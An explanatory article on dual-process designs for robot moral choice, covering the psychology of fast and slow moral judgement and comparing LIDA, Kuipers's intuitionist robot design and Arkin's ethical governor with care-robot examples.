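# Dual-process designs for robot moral choice: fast heuristic responses checked by a rule-based override

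## Fast and slow moral judgement, and how robots borrow it

A dual-process design for robot moral choice has two components. One quickly produces a response from shortcuts, habits or a trained model, and the other checks that response against a set of rules and can stop it. This division comes from a psychological theory of how people make moral judgements. There is no single standard dual-process system, but engineers have built all or part of the design into robots, mostly social robots and those that care for old or ill people.

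Suppose a nursing home resident asks a care robot for the box of painkillers on the shelf. The robot has already fetched her glasses, a blanket and the remote control that morning, and its immediate response is again to fetch the item. Before the arm moves, a second component checks the item against her records. The box contains medicine, her next dose is three hours away, and a rule forbids medicine outside the schedule, so the robot leaves the box on the shelf and offers to call a nurse.

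The *generator* is the component that proposed bringing the box. The *discriminator* is the component that tested the proposal against rules and rejected it (in image generation, the word instead names a kind of network). The *override* is the act of blocking, replacing or interrupting the generator's response. Here the robot replaced the errand with an offer to call someone. The first response came from a *heuristic*, a quick decision shortcut that uses little information and does not search through consequences. This heuristic is roughly "if a resident asks for an object within reach, bring it", which works well for glasses and blankets. A generator can also be a large trained model.

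### The theory and its reversal

Dual-process theories describe human thinking as an interaction between fast, intuitive processing and slower, more deliberate processing, often called System 1 and System 2. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, traces the theories' popularity to the 1970s, when they offered a neat explanation of why educated people get simple problems wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that first comes to mind for the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. On the traditional account, System 1 produces the ten-cent answer and correcting it takes System 2, but people often keep their first answer because they avoid mental effort when they already have a plausible one.

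Psychologists call this arrangement default-interventionist because the fast answer stands by default unless the slow process intervenes. Something has to trigger the slow process, and often nothing does. In a rival, parallel model, both processes run from the start, so a person feels drawn to both answers before choosing one.

Joshua Greene, then at Princeton, applied the scheme to moral judgement. He used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent a large harm by causing a smaller one. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a switch would send it onto another track, where it would kill one person. In a second version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people would throw the switch but would not push the stranger. Greene proposed that the thought of pushing triggers a strong automatic response against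 it, which deliberation seldom overcomes, while the thought of throwing the switch triggers a weak response or none.

Greene inferred from this that fast processing tends to yield deontological verdicts, which people defend by appeal to rights and duties, while slow processing tends to yield utilitarian (or consequentialist) verdicts, which rest on a count of costs and benefits. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, describe the theory as holding that a utilitarian answer usually takes mental resources to override an intuitive response against harming others. In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, intuition also comes first, and reasoning mostly follows to justify the verdict.

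The nursing-home robot reverses the roles that Greene's theory gives to fast and slow judgement in the footbridge case. In Greene's theory, the fast process produces the prohibition ("don't push him"), and the slow process calculates outcomes and may override it. In the robot, the fast process produces the useful errand, while the slow process holds the prohibition. An engineer who copied Greene faithfully would build a reflex against causing harm and a slower calculation that could overrule it whenever causing harm led to a better overall outcome. Most people who ask for a rule-based override want nearly the opposite. Some robot designs do use the slow component to simulate and score outcomes, so the reversal is common but not universal.

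Human reflection may not fit neatly into Greene's scheme either. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) count the conscious use of a rule as reasoning, alongside cost-benefit analysis, though their example is a utilitarian rule. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for one's choices raised sensitivity to moral norms but did not change sensitivity to consequences. If that result holds up, human reflection sometimes does the job that robot engineers give to the discriminator.

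When a large language model generates a response, the check on it can easily be faster than the generation. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for software practitioners, Roitman (2026) lists checking whether a generated response is safe to display among the jobs for small, fast models. Roitman puts such models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model. In such a system, calling the check "slow" refers more to its coming after the proposal than to how long it takes.

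### What the experiments found

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) reported two experiments. In each, nine people lay in a brain scanner and judged the actions in 60 dilemmas "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Two coders had sorted the moral dilemmas into personal ones (pushing the stranger, taking one person's organs to save five others) and impersonal ones (throwing the switch, keeping the money from a lost wallet). The remaining dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take the bus or the train.

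When people considered personal dilemmas, they showed more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier imaging studies had linked to emotion. They also showed less activity in areas linked to working memory, although the second experiment did not replicate this result in the right middle frontal gyrus. The second experiment also measured response times. People took longer to approve of an action in a personal dilemma than to disapprove of it, but there was no significant difference in the other dilemmas. Greene interpreted the delay as interference from an emotional response that people must overcome to approve, much as someone naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green must resist reading the word.

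Each experiment had only nine participants, and inferring an emotion from an active brain area is risky because most areas have more than one function. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie later reanalysed the reaction times and found a pattern that contradicted Greene's interpretation. Greene replied in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that they had confused the sorting of dilemmas with the dual-process theory itself, which had substantial other support. He had a point about the sorting, which he had offered in 2001 only as a first attempt. But brain scans alone cannot show that slow processing *causes* utilitarian answers. To test that, experimenters have to interfere with slow processing and see whether the answers change.

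Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies designed to impair or encourage slow processing during moral judgement. The studies came from 44 articles and had 14,003 participants in total. Some experimenters had people memorise a pattern of dots while they judged. Others tired them out beforehand (in a few cases by keeping them from sleep), told them to think carefully, or set a deadline or a compulsory delay. Greene's theory predicts fewer utilitarian answers when slow processing is impaired and more when it is encouraged.

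The pooled effect was g = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The effect is in the direction Greene expects, but it is tiny and just misses significance. For personal dilemmas alone, which Greene and his colleagues had recommended as the proper test, the effect was 0.03. Small studies with results against the theory were also nearly absent from the published record, which suggests that some never reached print. Trim-and-fill, a standard correction that estimates the missing results and adds them back, changed the pooled effect to −0.02. Another correction, PET-PEESE, changed it to −0.11, a significant result against the theory, though that method tends to overcorrect.

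Some subsets of the studies offer Greene's defenders some support. Studies with evidence that the deadline or memory task had worked as intended showed an effect of 0.11, which differs significantly from zero (p = 0.039) but not from the effect in the other studies. Student samples showed an effect of 0.15. But studies that combined several manipulations, which should be a stronger test, showed an effect of −0.09. Defenders can also argue that trolley problems are a poor measure of utilitarian thinking. Rehren finds this convincing but notes that it also weakens the case for the theory, since most of the evidence for it comes from the same dilemmas.

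The interval leaves little room for an average effect above an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small for a theory in which deliberation usually produces one of the two kinds of verdict. The evidence doesn't prove that the effect is zero, and the individual results vary enough that some manipulation may well work in some setting.

Bago and De Neys tested the corrective picture more directly in 2019. In their two-response method, as De Neys describes it, participants first answer a dilemma under a strict deadline while holding a complex visual pattern in memory, which leaves them little chance to deliberate. They then see the dilemma again and give a final answer with no time limit. Across several studies, one with 101 participants, the great majority of those whose final answer was utilitarian had given the same answer the first time. If utilitarian answers came from overriding an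 intuition, most of these people should have started with a deontological answer.

Both kinds of answer, then, seem to come up intuitively. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys traces the older picture to an assumption he calls exclusivity, roughly that only one of the two systems can produce a given kind of response. Greene has since granted that the utilitarian answer is not reliably slower, but he still argues for two processes. Part of his case is that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people far more likely to give utilitarian answers, while some studies of patients with hippocampal damage find a strong shift away from them. This would be hard to explain with a single process. On his revised account, one process attaches value directly to an action, based on past reward and punishment, and the other uses a representation of the action's consequences.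 Machine-learning researchers call the first kind model-free and the second model-based. This distinction may be more useful for robots than the one between fast and slow, since both kinds of process exist as algorithms.

Patil and colleagues supply the main recent evidence for the theory, from eight studies. The paper's text gives a total of 4,204 participants, but the samples in its table of studies add up to 3,411. The studies compared people instead of conditions, to test whether those who reason more, or better, also give more utilitarian answers. Two studies with standard dilemmas and measures of reasoning were inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of only 2.45 in favour of no association. In another study, which scanned 50 people, those with a thicker right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and controlled reasoning, tended to give more utilitarian answers.

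Patil and colleagues used process dissociation in the other five studies. Standard dilemmas cannot distinguish people who are good at weighing benefits from people who are merely untroubled by harm, because both will approve of the sacrifice. Process dissociation pairs each dilemma with a second version. In one pair, the first version involves harming animals to find a life-saving drug, where the rule against harm and the count of benefits conflict. The second involves harming them for a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth, where the two agree. A person's utilitarian score is the rate at which they reject harm when the two agree minus the rate at which they reject it when the two conflict. A separate score measures aversion to harm. Four of the five studies also measured reasoning by performance in learning tasks, so flattering self-descriptions could not produce the result. Overall, they report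 that reasoning was associated with utilitarian preferences and unrelated to concern about harm.

Rehren's result and this one can both be right. People who like to reason might become more utilitarian over the years, until the utilitarian answer comes to them immediately, whether or not they face a deadline. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would also fit the two-response findings. Something similar can happen in robots, where a slow process can retrain a fast one.

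### What a designer can take from the theory

If every command to the nursing-home robot's arm has to pass the check, a command that fails never reaches the arm. This depends only on the robot's wiring and code, so it holds even if the sceptics are right that people hardly ever overcome a moral intuition by deliberating. For the same reason, the way people make moral judgements is no reason to expect the override to work in a robot, and it would have been a weak reason even if Greene's original theory had passed every test. The evidence has to come from the robot itself, through trials, proofs about its code and counts of its errors.

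The analogy can also mislead by implying that slow judgement is better judgement. De Neys calls this the normative fallacy and gives a counterexample from work by Beilock and DeCaro. People asked whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder can work through the steps or use the shortcut that even numbers usually divide evenly. On tests where the shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower cognitive capacity did better, since the others tended to calculate and sometimes slipped. Similarly, a discriminator isn't right just because it is deliberate. If the medication schedule is out of date, even a careful check against it produces a mistake. And a rule that is right in general can be wrong in a particular case, as people recognise when they judge that someone may break it.

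One useful warning from the default-interventionist picture is that the slow process often fails to start. A designer must decide whether the check runs on every proposal or only on some, and in a few designs the robot learns when to run it.

### Where the override sits

A *gate* checks a single proposal before it reaches the robot's motors or voice, as the check on the painkillers does. It can stop any act it recognises as forbidden before the act begins, but it cannot supply an act the generator failed to propose, except for a fixed fallback set by the designer. If a resident has fallen and the generator proposes to go on dusting, a gate helps only if some rule forbids dusting at that moment.

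With a *chooser*, the robot has several candidate actions (bring the box, refuse, call the nurse, do nothing), and the override ranks them and selects one. A chooser can deal with harmful omissions only if one of the candidates would prevent the harm, because it cannot select an action that isn't on the list. When every candidate is bad, it selects the least bad one, unless the designer has also set a minimum score.

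Some actions are permissible at the start but go wrong partway through. For example, a resident may step into the path of a robot carrying hot tea down a corridor. The gate approved the errand a minute earlier and does not check it again. An *interrupter* monitors the action in progress and can stop it. It cannot undo harm already done, such as when the robot has just read out a private diagnosis in the dining room. Stopping can also create a new danger, for example if the robot freezes halfway through lifting a patient out of bed.

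A *teacher* changes what the generator will propose later, but it does not stop a bad proposal now. For instance, it might retrain the generator each night on the day's refusals, until the generator immediately proposes "call the nurse" when someone requests painkillers. Unlike a gate, a teacher can make bad proposals rarer, but a mistaken lesson will affect every later proposal until someone corrects it.

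Designers can combine these positions, and often should. A robot with a gate but no interrupter cannot withdraw its approval once an action starts, which is tolerable for a spoken sentence but much less so for ten minutes of physical care.

### Reliability and predictability

*Reliability* is how often the whole system does what its rules require. *Predictability* is how well a designer or user can say in advance what the robot will do. A robot can have either without the other, so a rule-based override does not necessarily provide both. A robot that hands out pills at eight every evening, whether or not the resident has already taken them, is predictable but unreliable. A trained model that follows the rules in 999 of 1,000 cases is reliable by most standards, but nobody may be able to predict which case it will get wrong.

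Two kinds of error by the discriminator bear on reliability. A *missed violation* is an impermissible action that it lets through, and a *false alarm* is a permissible action that it blocks. For a gate the arithmetic is short. Let p be the share of the generator's proposals that are impermissible, m the share of those that the discriminator misses, and f the share of permissible proposals that it wrongly blocks. If the rules also require the robot to carry out permissible requests, and a correct block counts as a success, then

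reliability = 1 − pm − (1 − p)f.

With invented but not unreasonable values of p = 0.05, m = 0.10 and f = 0.02, missed violations make up 0.5% of all proposals and false alarms 1.9%, so reliability is 97.6%. A better generator, with p = 0.01, cuts missed violations to 0.1% with no change to the discriminator. The discriminator's error rates alone therefore do not determine how often the robot will do something forbidden.

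A robot can also miss a violation when the rule itself is good. If it misidentifies the painkillers in its camera image as a packet of mints, it won't apply the rule about medicine.

Readable rules help people predict what a robot will not do more than what it will do. Someone who knows the rule about medicine, and trusts the camera, can predict that the robot will not bring the painkillers three hours early. The robot's choice among the permitted actions depends on the generator, and if the generator is a trained model, that choice is about as hard to predict as it would be without the rules.

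## Two designs modelled on the human mind: LIDA and Kuipers's layered architecture

Two robot designs based on models of human thinking use slow deliberation at different times. In LIDA, a general model of the mind from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, deliberation comes before the act and can stop it. In a design by Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, it mostly comes afterwards and changes what the robot does in future.

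LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) described how LIDA could make moral decisions. They claimed that many such decisions need no special moral faculty, because the mechanisms used to plan a drive to the airport can also be used to decide whether to copy software illegally.

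### LIDA's cycle and its fast routes

LIDA repeats a short cycle of perceiving, attending and acting. It recognises objects and events in the sensor data, adds any memories they call up, and assembles a model of the current situation in a short-term store called the workspace. The model usually contains too much to act on at once, so parts of it compete for attention, and LIDA broadcasts the winning part to every module of the program. The idea of this broadcast comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which a person is conscious of whatever information reaches all of the brain's specialised processes. LIDA's developers call the broadcast content "conscious" only in this functional sense.

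The broadcast then activates stored templates, each pairing a context with an action and its likely result, and the program selects one action. Feelings motivate this choice. Each feeling has a positive or negative value and a current strength, and a feeling in the broadcast makes the templates associated with it more likely to be selected. Wallach and colleagues estimate that a human cycle takes about 300 milliseconds. Because cycles overlap, a person can go through five to ten a second.

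In this model, people make nearly all their choices in a single cycle, including most moral ones. For example, a driver who knows the way turns left at the right street without debating it. An alarm, such as the response to a car cutting in, is even faster. It takes less than about 50 milliseconds and skips the workspace, the broadcast and the usual selection of an action, so there is no time for an objection.

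Deliberation generally starts when a situation seems new. This saves computation, but it is risky in a care robot because a dangerous request can look familiar. For example, a robot that safely served pudding to the resident in room four yesterday might serve it there again today without deliberating, even though the room now has a new resident who is diabetic.

### How a rule becomes an objection

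In the deliberate route, a proposed action goes ahead unless an objection comes up in time. The idea goes back to William James, who in 1890 described voluntary action as a contest between ideas. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a thirsty person who thinks of orange juice but finds it too sweet, thinks of beer but decides it is too early, and then returns to orange juice because it is more nutritious. When no further objection comes up, the person drinks the juice.

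LIDA assigns each of these thoughts to a small program that scans the workspace for its own kind of content and tries to get it broadcast. Proposers suggest actions, objectors give reasons against them, and supporters give reasons for them. The first broadcast of a proposal starts a timer. An objection stops and resets the timer, and a supporting reason or a new proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out, LIDA carries out the proposal unless an emergency intervenes.

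LIDA stores rules in its memory for facts, not in a separate module, and a rule enters a decision only when something in the proposal triggers its retrieval. Suppose an employee who uses Photoshop at work is tempted to copy it onto a home computer. The proposal includes the idea of copying, which memory associates with stealing, and this association retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector combines the two into the thought that copying Photoshop would be stealing, and once this thought reaches the broadcast, the timer stops. A supporter can retrieve a rule in the same way.

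So the rule has an effect only if the association exists and the retrieval is fast enough. An agent that had never connected copying with stealing could have the rule in memory and copy the program anyway. Better wording of the rule would not prevent this. A gate like the one on the painkillers blocks the act until the check has passed, whereas LIDA goes ahead if no objection is raised.

Wallach and colleagues call LIDA morally neutral and say that an agent with strongly reinforced impulses may well act on them without considering anyone else's needs.

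### When proposals and objections alternate

The employee could argue with himself for a long time. Copying would be stealing, but he would use the program for company projects, though also for his own. Wallach and colleagues admit that a LIDA agent could get caught in such a loop, and they offer three ways out. Each time a proposer, objector or supporter has its content broadcast, its activation falls, so it is less likely to be broadcast again. The timer also gets a little shorter with every restart. A supervising process could also end a long argument by picking an option, though nobody had implemented this part by 2010.

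The shrinking timer can change the outcome. Suppose it starts at two seconds and loses a fifth of its length at each restart, and the rule against stealing always takes one second to produce an objection. The successive limits are 2.0, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82 seconds. The objection arrives in time in the first four rounds but too late in the fifth, although neither the act nor the rule has changed.

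A strongly activated rule can still outlast a weak proposal, and the agent then has to find another proposal that meets the objection. But an approaching deadline makes the timer shorten faster, and Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure will sometimes force a decision while objections remain. They think moral decisions are often this messy, which seems right about people but is worrying in a safety mechanism, because a prohibition on fatal drug doses should not lose force just because the robot has already considered it four times. A designer could let proposals weaken while exempting the gravest prohibitions, and could keep the timer from shrinking below the time an objection needs, but the 2010 model includes neither safeguard.

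LIDA's deliberation checks its fast responses imperfectly, but it also shapes later ones. If the same rule keeps coming up in similar situations, LIDA may form a concept such as "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it" and attach negative feelings to it. The concept then stops the proposal to copy from arising. Permissions can become automatic too. An agent that has concluded through deliberation that a licence allows a second copy at home may later make one without deliberating.

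### Madl and Franklin's simulated care robot

Tamas Madl and Franklin later applied LIDA to care robots in "Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture", a chapter in *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, edited by Trappl (2015). They thought a complete ethics was too difficult to program with the methods of the time, even if people could agree on one. They therefore tried to narrow the problem by limiting the robot to a few tasks, so that its designers would need to consider only a few ways it could do wrong.

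Some constraints are mechanical. A weak, slow arm can't do much harm whatever the software does. Designers can also limit the fast responses, for instance by excluding a full swing of the arm from the possible movements or by linking dangerous acts to a negative feeling. Explicit rules would constrain deliberation by serving as objections, as in the Photoshop case. In principle, a robot could also examine its own rules, perhaps by simulating their use in many situations to check whether they meet Kant's requirement to act only on principles everyone could follow. Madl and Franklin considered this intractable with the computing power and cognitive models they had.

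The design is "incrementalist" because developers build up its rules gradually. They start with a few behaviours whose consequences they understand, test the robot, and add or change constraints as needed. Madl and Franklin borrow a practice from software engineering in which programmers write the test before the feature. A test for falls, for example, simulates a person falling and lists the acceptable outcomes, such as calling for help at once. Developers might later add a behaviour that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot then heads for the socket while someone lies on the floor, the fall test fails, and the developers know that the new behaviour needs a constraint.

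The chapter suggests drawing tests from legal cases and UNESCO's bioethics casebooks. It also suggests running the tests while the robot is in service and switching it off if it fails one, since newly learned behaviour could break a rule it used to follow. This is sensible engineering and would work as well for a robot not based on LIDA, but the tests cover only situations that someone thought to write down.

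The robot, CareBot, exists only in a simulated two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, medication and a power outlet. It fetches things and can alert a caregiver if a patient's vital signs are absent. In the main example, CareBot has reached one patient with his food when another calls out, and the two situations compete for the broadcast. Madl and Franklin write that the delivery would "presumably" win unless the call was a medical emergency, which a suitable detector would weight much more heavily. That wording suggests they are illustrating the design more than reporting a trial.

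Most of what would make CareBot a moral decision-maker existed only as a specification:

| Part of the design | Status in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Choosing an action in a single cycle | Running in LIDA software agents |
| Limits on speed and on the weight of objects | Part of the simulation |
| Moral rules recalled from memory | Specified only |
| Deliberation with proposers and objectors | Specified for LIDA; a version ran in IDA |
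| Imagining and comparing outcomes | Too undeveloped to use |
| Examining the rules themselves | Beyond what the software supported |
| Control of a physical robot | In progress, on a PR2 research robot |

### Haidt's model and Kuipers's robot

In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) follows Haidt's social intuitionist model, which describes moral judgement through six links within and between two people, A and B. An event gives A an immediate intuition, which determines her judgement. She then looks for reasons, mainly to justify the judgement to other people. Her reasons, or just the example of her judgement, may change B's intuitions. B influences A in the same ways, so communities tend to converge on shared judgements and justifications. In the two remaining links, which are rarer, A's reasoning may overturn her own judgement, or private reflection may give her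 a new intuition.

The two-response experiments by Bago and De Neys fit the claim that reasoning seldom overturns a first judgement, but they do not show that people reasoned only to justify that judgement.

In Kuipers's design, the fast component is a set of rules, each triggered when the current situation matches its pattern. The rules' categories come from Haidt's six foundations of moral intuition: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. Kuipers represents harm, for example, as a change between two episodes, in which a person who was happy or satisfied becomes sad or needy because of someone else's action. When a scene matches this pattern, the rule immediately produces a negative evaluation. If the robot does not yet know how to respond, it can learn a response by trial and error, using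 the strength of the match as a reward signal.

A slower process then describes, justifies and explains the fast judgement. Revision takes even longer and happens through other people. A companion paper, *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016), gives the example of slavery, which societies accepted for millennia before they largely agreed that it was wrong. The results of such slow collective deliberation are "compiled" into rules that an individual or a robot can apply at once.

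Consequences matter in this scheme mainly through the choice of rules. Kuipers discusses a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man, already sedated for a colonoscopy, and taking his organs. Five lives outweigh one, but if people knew that hospitals did this, fewer would come for colonoscopies and more would die of undetected cancer. A profession can work this out over years and teach its members the resulting rule, so nobody should have to work it out at the operating table.

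The slow process in this design is a teacher because it starts after the fast rules have delivered their judgement, when the robot may already have acted, and its products are explanations for other people. Haidt's rare link from reasoning back to one's own judgement could in principle serve as a gate, but the architecture Kuipers recommends for robots gives reasoning no such job. In terms of the earlier formula for reliability, no discriminator catches the generator's mistakes, so m is 1 and f is 0, which leaves

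reliability = 1 − p.

The only way to improve the robot is to lower p, the share of impermissible proposals, and that takes time and many corrections.

Kuipers's practical reason for this arrangement is that moral problems often arise suddenly. If a child steps out in front of a self-driving car, the car has no time to weigh the child's life against its passengers'. Kuipers thinks the car should already have been driving slowly, and visibly taking care, on a narrow street where a child might appear. He thinks it is a mistake to ask what the car should do once the child steps out, because that question has no right answer.

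This is a good argument for cars but not for every robot, because a care robot asked for dessert can easily take three seconds to respond.

### One dessert in both designs

In a test case from Madl and Franklin, a diabetic patient has asked CareBot for a dessert with a very high sugar content, and CareBot is already carrying it to him.

The simplest remedy in Madl and Franklin's chapter uses no explicit rule. Within a single cycle, detectors for sugary food activate a feeling of concern, which favours a behaviour that alerts a caregiver or doctor, who can explain the danger to the patient or suggest something else. Calling for help and handing over the dessert compete on strength of activation, and no separate discriminator checks the winner, so the override is a chooser inside the generator. If the designers set the concern too low, the patient gets the dessert. If the detectors respond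 to sugar regardless of who will eat it, CareBot will raise a false alarm about cake for someone without diabetes.

In the chapter's example, the robot deliberates when no human answers the call. It can respect the patient's autonomy and hand over the dessert, or protect his health and ask him to wait until someone comes. With the timer from the 2010 model, the decision might go like this. The proposal to hand over the dessert starts the timer. The robot associates the dessert with sugar and the patient's record with diabetes, and retrieves a rule against the combination, so an objection stops the timer. A supporting argument, that he is an adult and asked for the dessert, starts a slightly shorter timer. Then a new proposal, to ask him to wait, meets no objection, and the robot adopts it.

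He may not want to wait, though. If he keeps asking, each request might revive the first proposal while the objection weakens with use. In the model, the outcome depends on the activation levels, so a nurse who had read the rule could not predict it.

Kuipers discusses cars, bullying and trolleys, so what his robot would do in this case is an inference from his general scheme. Bringing the dessert looks like care, because the man wants it and is pleased to get it. The harm comes later, when his blood sugar rises, and the robot's cameras can't detect it. Unless the robot already has a rule about diabetics, it hands over the dessert. If anyone asks why, the robot uses its slow process to explain that it was respecting his wishes. A nurse then objects and gives her reasons, and after enough corrections of this kind the robot refuses such requests immediately.

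The designs therefore differ most over the first dessert. LIDA might stop it if its memory connects dessert, sugar and diabetes in time, but Kuipers's robot can do so only if someone has already taught it the rule. By the hundredth dessert the two may behave similarly, because LIDA's deliberations also turn into quick responses.

The two designs would still learn from different feedback. A LIDA agent compares what it predicted with what happened, and a mismatch makes the action more or less likely next time. Kuipers's robot depends much more on how people react, so on a ward where tired staff give in to every request, it could learn to give in as well.

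### Evidence from working robots

The papers that propose these designs contain no evidence for either from a working robot. Wallach and colleagues wrote that their answers to the open problems would at first be theories with no proof of concept. Madl and Franklin do not report how often CareBot chose correctly, how many violations it missed or how it compared with a simpler program. The part that would have tested the override, by letting a rule stop a proposal, was not running. IDA did deliberate, but only about which postings to give sailors.

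LIDA still attracts some philosophical interest. Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, cites LIDA models as a rudimentary example of AI systems that can weigh reasons before they decide, but does not measure how well the design works.

Kuipers did not build this design. He lists what such a robot would first need, including the ability to recognise harm in video, infer people's intentions and learn from their explanations. In 2016, computer vision could not recognise the moral content of a scene, but image models have improved a great deal since then, so that obstacle is probably smaller now. Kuipers also leaves open how anyone could check that a proposed moral rule makes people better off, except in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether the robot's community is teaching it the right rules.

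## Arkin's ethical governor, from weapons to care robots

In LIDA, an act goes ahead unless an objection comes up in time. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, built the opposite default into his ethical governor, which blocks a dangerous act until a check clears it. He developed it for armed military robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. He and his colleagues later adapted it to a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease get along with their caregivers.

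The ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, a mechanical device that kept the engine running within safe bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the ethical governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the actuators that carry them out. Every lethal response has to pass through it.

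### How the governor works

The fast component is a behavioural controller. Much of it consists of reactive behaviours, which respond directly to what the sensors detect, such as turning aside when an obstacle appears. Arkin and his colleagues write Sᵢ for the current situation, ρ for the response the controller proposes and P for the set of all responses the robot could make. A set of constraints, C, determines which responses in P are permissible. C contains prohibitions (C_forbid) and obligations (C_oblige), which in the military version come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

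When a proposal arrives, the governor first turns the sensor data, the mission information and the proposal itself into statements that are either true or false. It then retrieves the active constraints and evaluates the prohibitions. Each is a short logical formula. One of the military prohibitions, for example, applies if the robot has identified a target AND the target is close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the response. If none does, it evaluates the obligations, and at least one must apply before the robot may fire. In compact form, with ø for doing nothing:

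G(ρ) = ρ if no prohibition is true and at least one obligation is true; otherwise G(ρ) = ø or a permissible alternative.

If the governor blocks an action, it reports the constraint responsible to the robot's planner, which can look for another way to do the job, and alerts the human operator. If it permits the action, it then searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to succeed with the least harm to bystanders.

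The same logic can run on a care robot that serves drinks. Suppose the robot has one prohibition and one obligation. The prohibition applies when the robot is about to serve a drink AND the resident is under a fasting order. The obligation applies when the resident has asked for a drink OR has dangerously low blood sugar.

| Situation and proposal | Prohibition true? | Obligation true? | Output |
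|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for water and may drink; serve water | No | Yes | Serve water |
| She asked for water but has surgery soon and must fast; serve water | Yes | Yes | ø, alert a nurse |
| Nobody asked, but her glass is empty; serve water | No | No | ø |
| She must fast, but her blood sugar is dangerously low; serve juice | Yes | Yes | ø, alert a nurse |

The third row is a false alarm, because topping up a glass of water is harmless. The rule that caused it suits a weapon, since a drone shouldn't fire merely because nothing forbids firing. A care robot would need this rule only for risky acts.

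The second and fourth rows have the same output although the situations are very different. The governor evaluates prohibitions first, and no obligation, however urgent, can outweigh one. The resident with low blood sugar then depends on how fast the nurse comes. Arkin and his colleagues treat the null response, doing nothing, as ethically permissible. That makes sense when the alternative is killing someone, but in a nursing home it can be the worst option.

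They also chose a simple logic because the laws of war are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. They thought deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about obligation and permission, would suit health care better.

The governor recomputes its evidence each time it receives a proposal. If a robot drives down a corridor in many small steps, each a new proposal, the governor can therefore stop it partway.

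All of this depends on the statements being true. Arkin and his colleagues assume that a robot can identify its targets accurately, with a measure of its own uncertainty, and they concede that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. (A 2026 governor for robot arms relies on a learned risk score instead.)

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which the drone is prohibited from attacking, so it blocks the attack and reports the reason. This shows that the code does what its programmers intended in a case they chose. It doesn't measure how often the governor misses violations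 or raises false alarms, which would require many cases, including some with wrong or missing evidence.

### Simulated guilt

A second component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after it has done harm. It keeps a number called guilt, a term that Arkin and his colleagues say does not imply any feeling. Guilt goes up when a human operator criticises the robot, or when the robot assesses that damage of some type exceeded what it predicted before the act by more than a set tolerance.

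The size of the increase comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which originally gave the probability that a person would feel guilty. The adaptor uses it for an amount:

guilt = a(β − θ), where β = Σ σₖβₖ + τ.

Each βₖ measures one kind of harm, and σₖ is its weight. The term τ comes from operator input, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1.

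In one simulated mission, a drone predicts no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, then drops a guided bomb that kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. With a = 0.75, the adaptor computes 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, on a scale where 100 disables every weapon. The deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of this. The rest comes from harm beyond what the target's military importance allowed, with 37.5 for the deaths and 18.75 for the building. Arkin and his colleagues call these weights arbitrary placeholders, so they shouldn't be read as a moral view, but much of the adaptor's behaviour depends on numbers like these, which someone has to make up.

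As guilt accumulates, the robot loses its weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Once guilt exceeds the maximum, the set of permissible lethal responses becomes empty (P_ethical = ø) until a review after the mission, though the robot can still do reconnaissance.

A care robot could use the same scheme for drinks. It might lose permission to carry soup at a guilt level of 20, hot tea at 50 and bottled water at 100. After a spill that raised its guilt to 30, it would keep carrying tea and water but leave the soup to the staff until someone had reviewed the accident. That seems a reasonable precaution, but the scaling factor is less attractive for care work. Arkin's group lowers it for important missions, so that the same harm produces less guilt. The robot would therefore restrict itself least on a short-staffed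 ward where every errand is urgent.

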